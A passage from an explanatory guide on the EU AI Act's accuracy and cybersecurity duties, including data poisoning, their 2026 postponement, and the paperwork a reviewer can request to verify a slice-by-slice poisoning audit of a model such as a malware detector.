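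Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and cybersecurity. Their security measures must include, where appropriate, ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The developer must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article sets no minimum score and does not specify which checks are enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in this article and in the matching rules for general-purpose models.

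The clearest requirement to report results by group is in Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation a developer must prepare. The documentation must include the system's overall expected accuracy and its accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom it will be used. This is narrower than a poisoning audit because it covers only groups of people, not other slices such as types of document or file.

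Lawmakers postponed all these duties in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The dates now depend on the kind of system:

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and education | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Products under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

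Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates are fixed, so developers should not expect another delay if the standards are late again. It also describes an exemption for systems already on the market before their date, which come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring model released in 2026 could therefore remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank.

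Many models aren't subject to these duties. The Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from its definition of safety components, so an ordinary malware detector would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Since August 2025, they have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The summary can help an auditor identify untrusted sources, but it doesn't show whether anyone checked them for poison.

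### Documents a reviewer should request

No official text sets out a complete slice-by-slice audit, so a reviewer has to judge an audit from its paperwork. The auditor produces most of this paperwork while choosing slices, testing them and checking the training records.

| Document | What it should contain | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Slice definitions | The exact rule for each slice, dated before the first test | Slices that appear only in the results, or only in the plan |
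| Example counts | Examples per slice after removing near-copies, and the smallest fall the test could reliably detect | Small groups merged into "other" |
| Label sources | Who labelled the test examples and assigned them to slices, and how the examples arrived | Test labels from the same service as the training labels |
| Thresholds | The score or number of misses that flags a slice, the baseline, and any correction for multiple tests | Thresholds dated after the results |
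| Results and decisions | The score of every slice, and the cause, repair and retest for each flagged one | Flagged slices with no explanation |
| Training data log | The source, contributor and date of each record, and which records people or filters checked | Sources lost when datasets were merged |

For the attacked malware family, the entry might record that the auditor defined the slice by code similarity on 2 March and on 9 March tested the detector on 20 files from customers' machines, which the developer's own analysts had labelled. The detector missed 16, above the threshold of seven. Analysts then found and corrected 100 false labels from two accounts, and the retrained detector caught 18 of 20 new files. A reviewer can check each of these steps, which would be impossible if the entry read only "Issue investigated and resolved".

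A flagged slice doesn't always need a repair. The developer may decide that the model is unsuitable for that group and warn users, or show that the test labels were wrong. The reviewer needs to know who made the decision and on what evidence.

Dates on documents are easy to change. To prove that it set the slices and thresholds before testing, the developer can send the reviewer a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that lists them in advance. If anyone edits the file later, its fingerprint will no longer match.

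The reviewer should also ask for the model's prediction on every test example, along with the example's label and slice, and use them to recalculate a few scores. Where privacy law prevents the developer from sharing group labels, the reviewer can supply the code for calculating the scores and watch the developer run it.

Reviewers should also check how many slices were flagged. In the earlier test of 200 malware families with a threshold of four misses, a detector with a true recall of 95% on every family would be expected to produce a few false alarms, and the probability of no flags at all would be only about 4%. If no family is flagged, the detector may simply be better than 95% on most families, but the reviewer should ask to see the raw counts before accepting that explanation.
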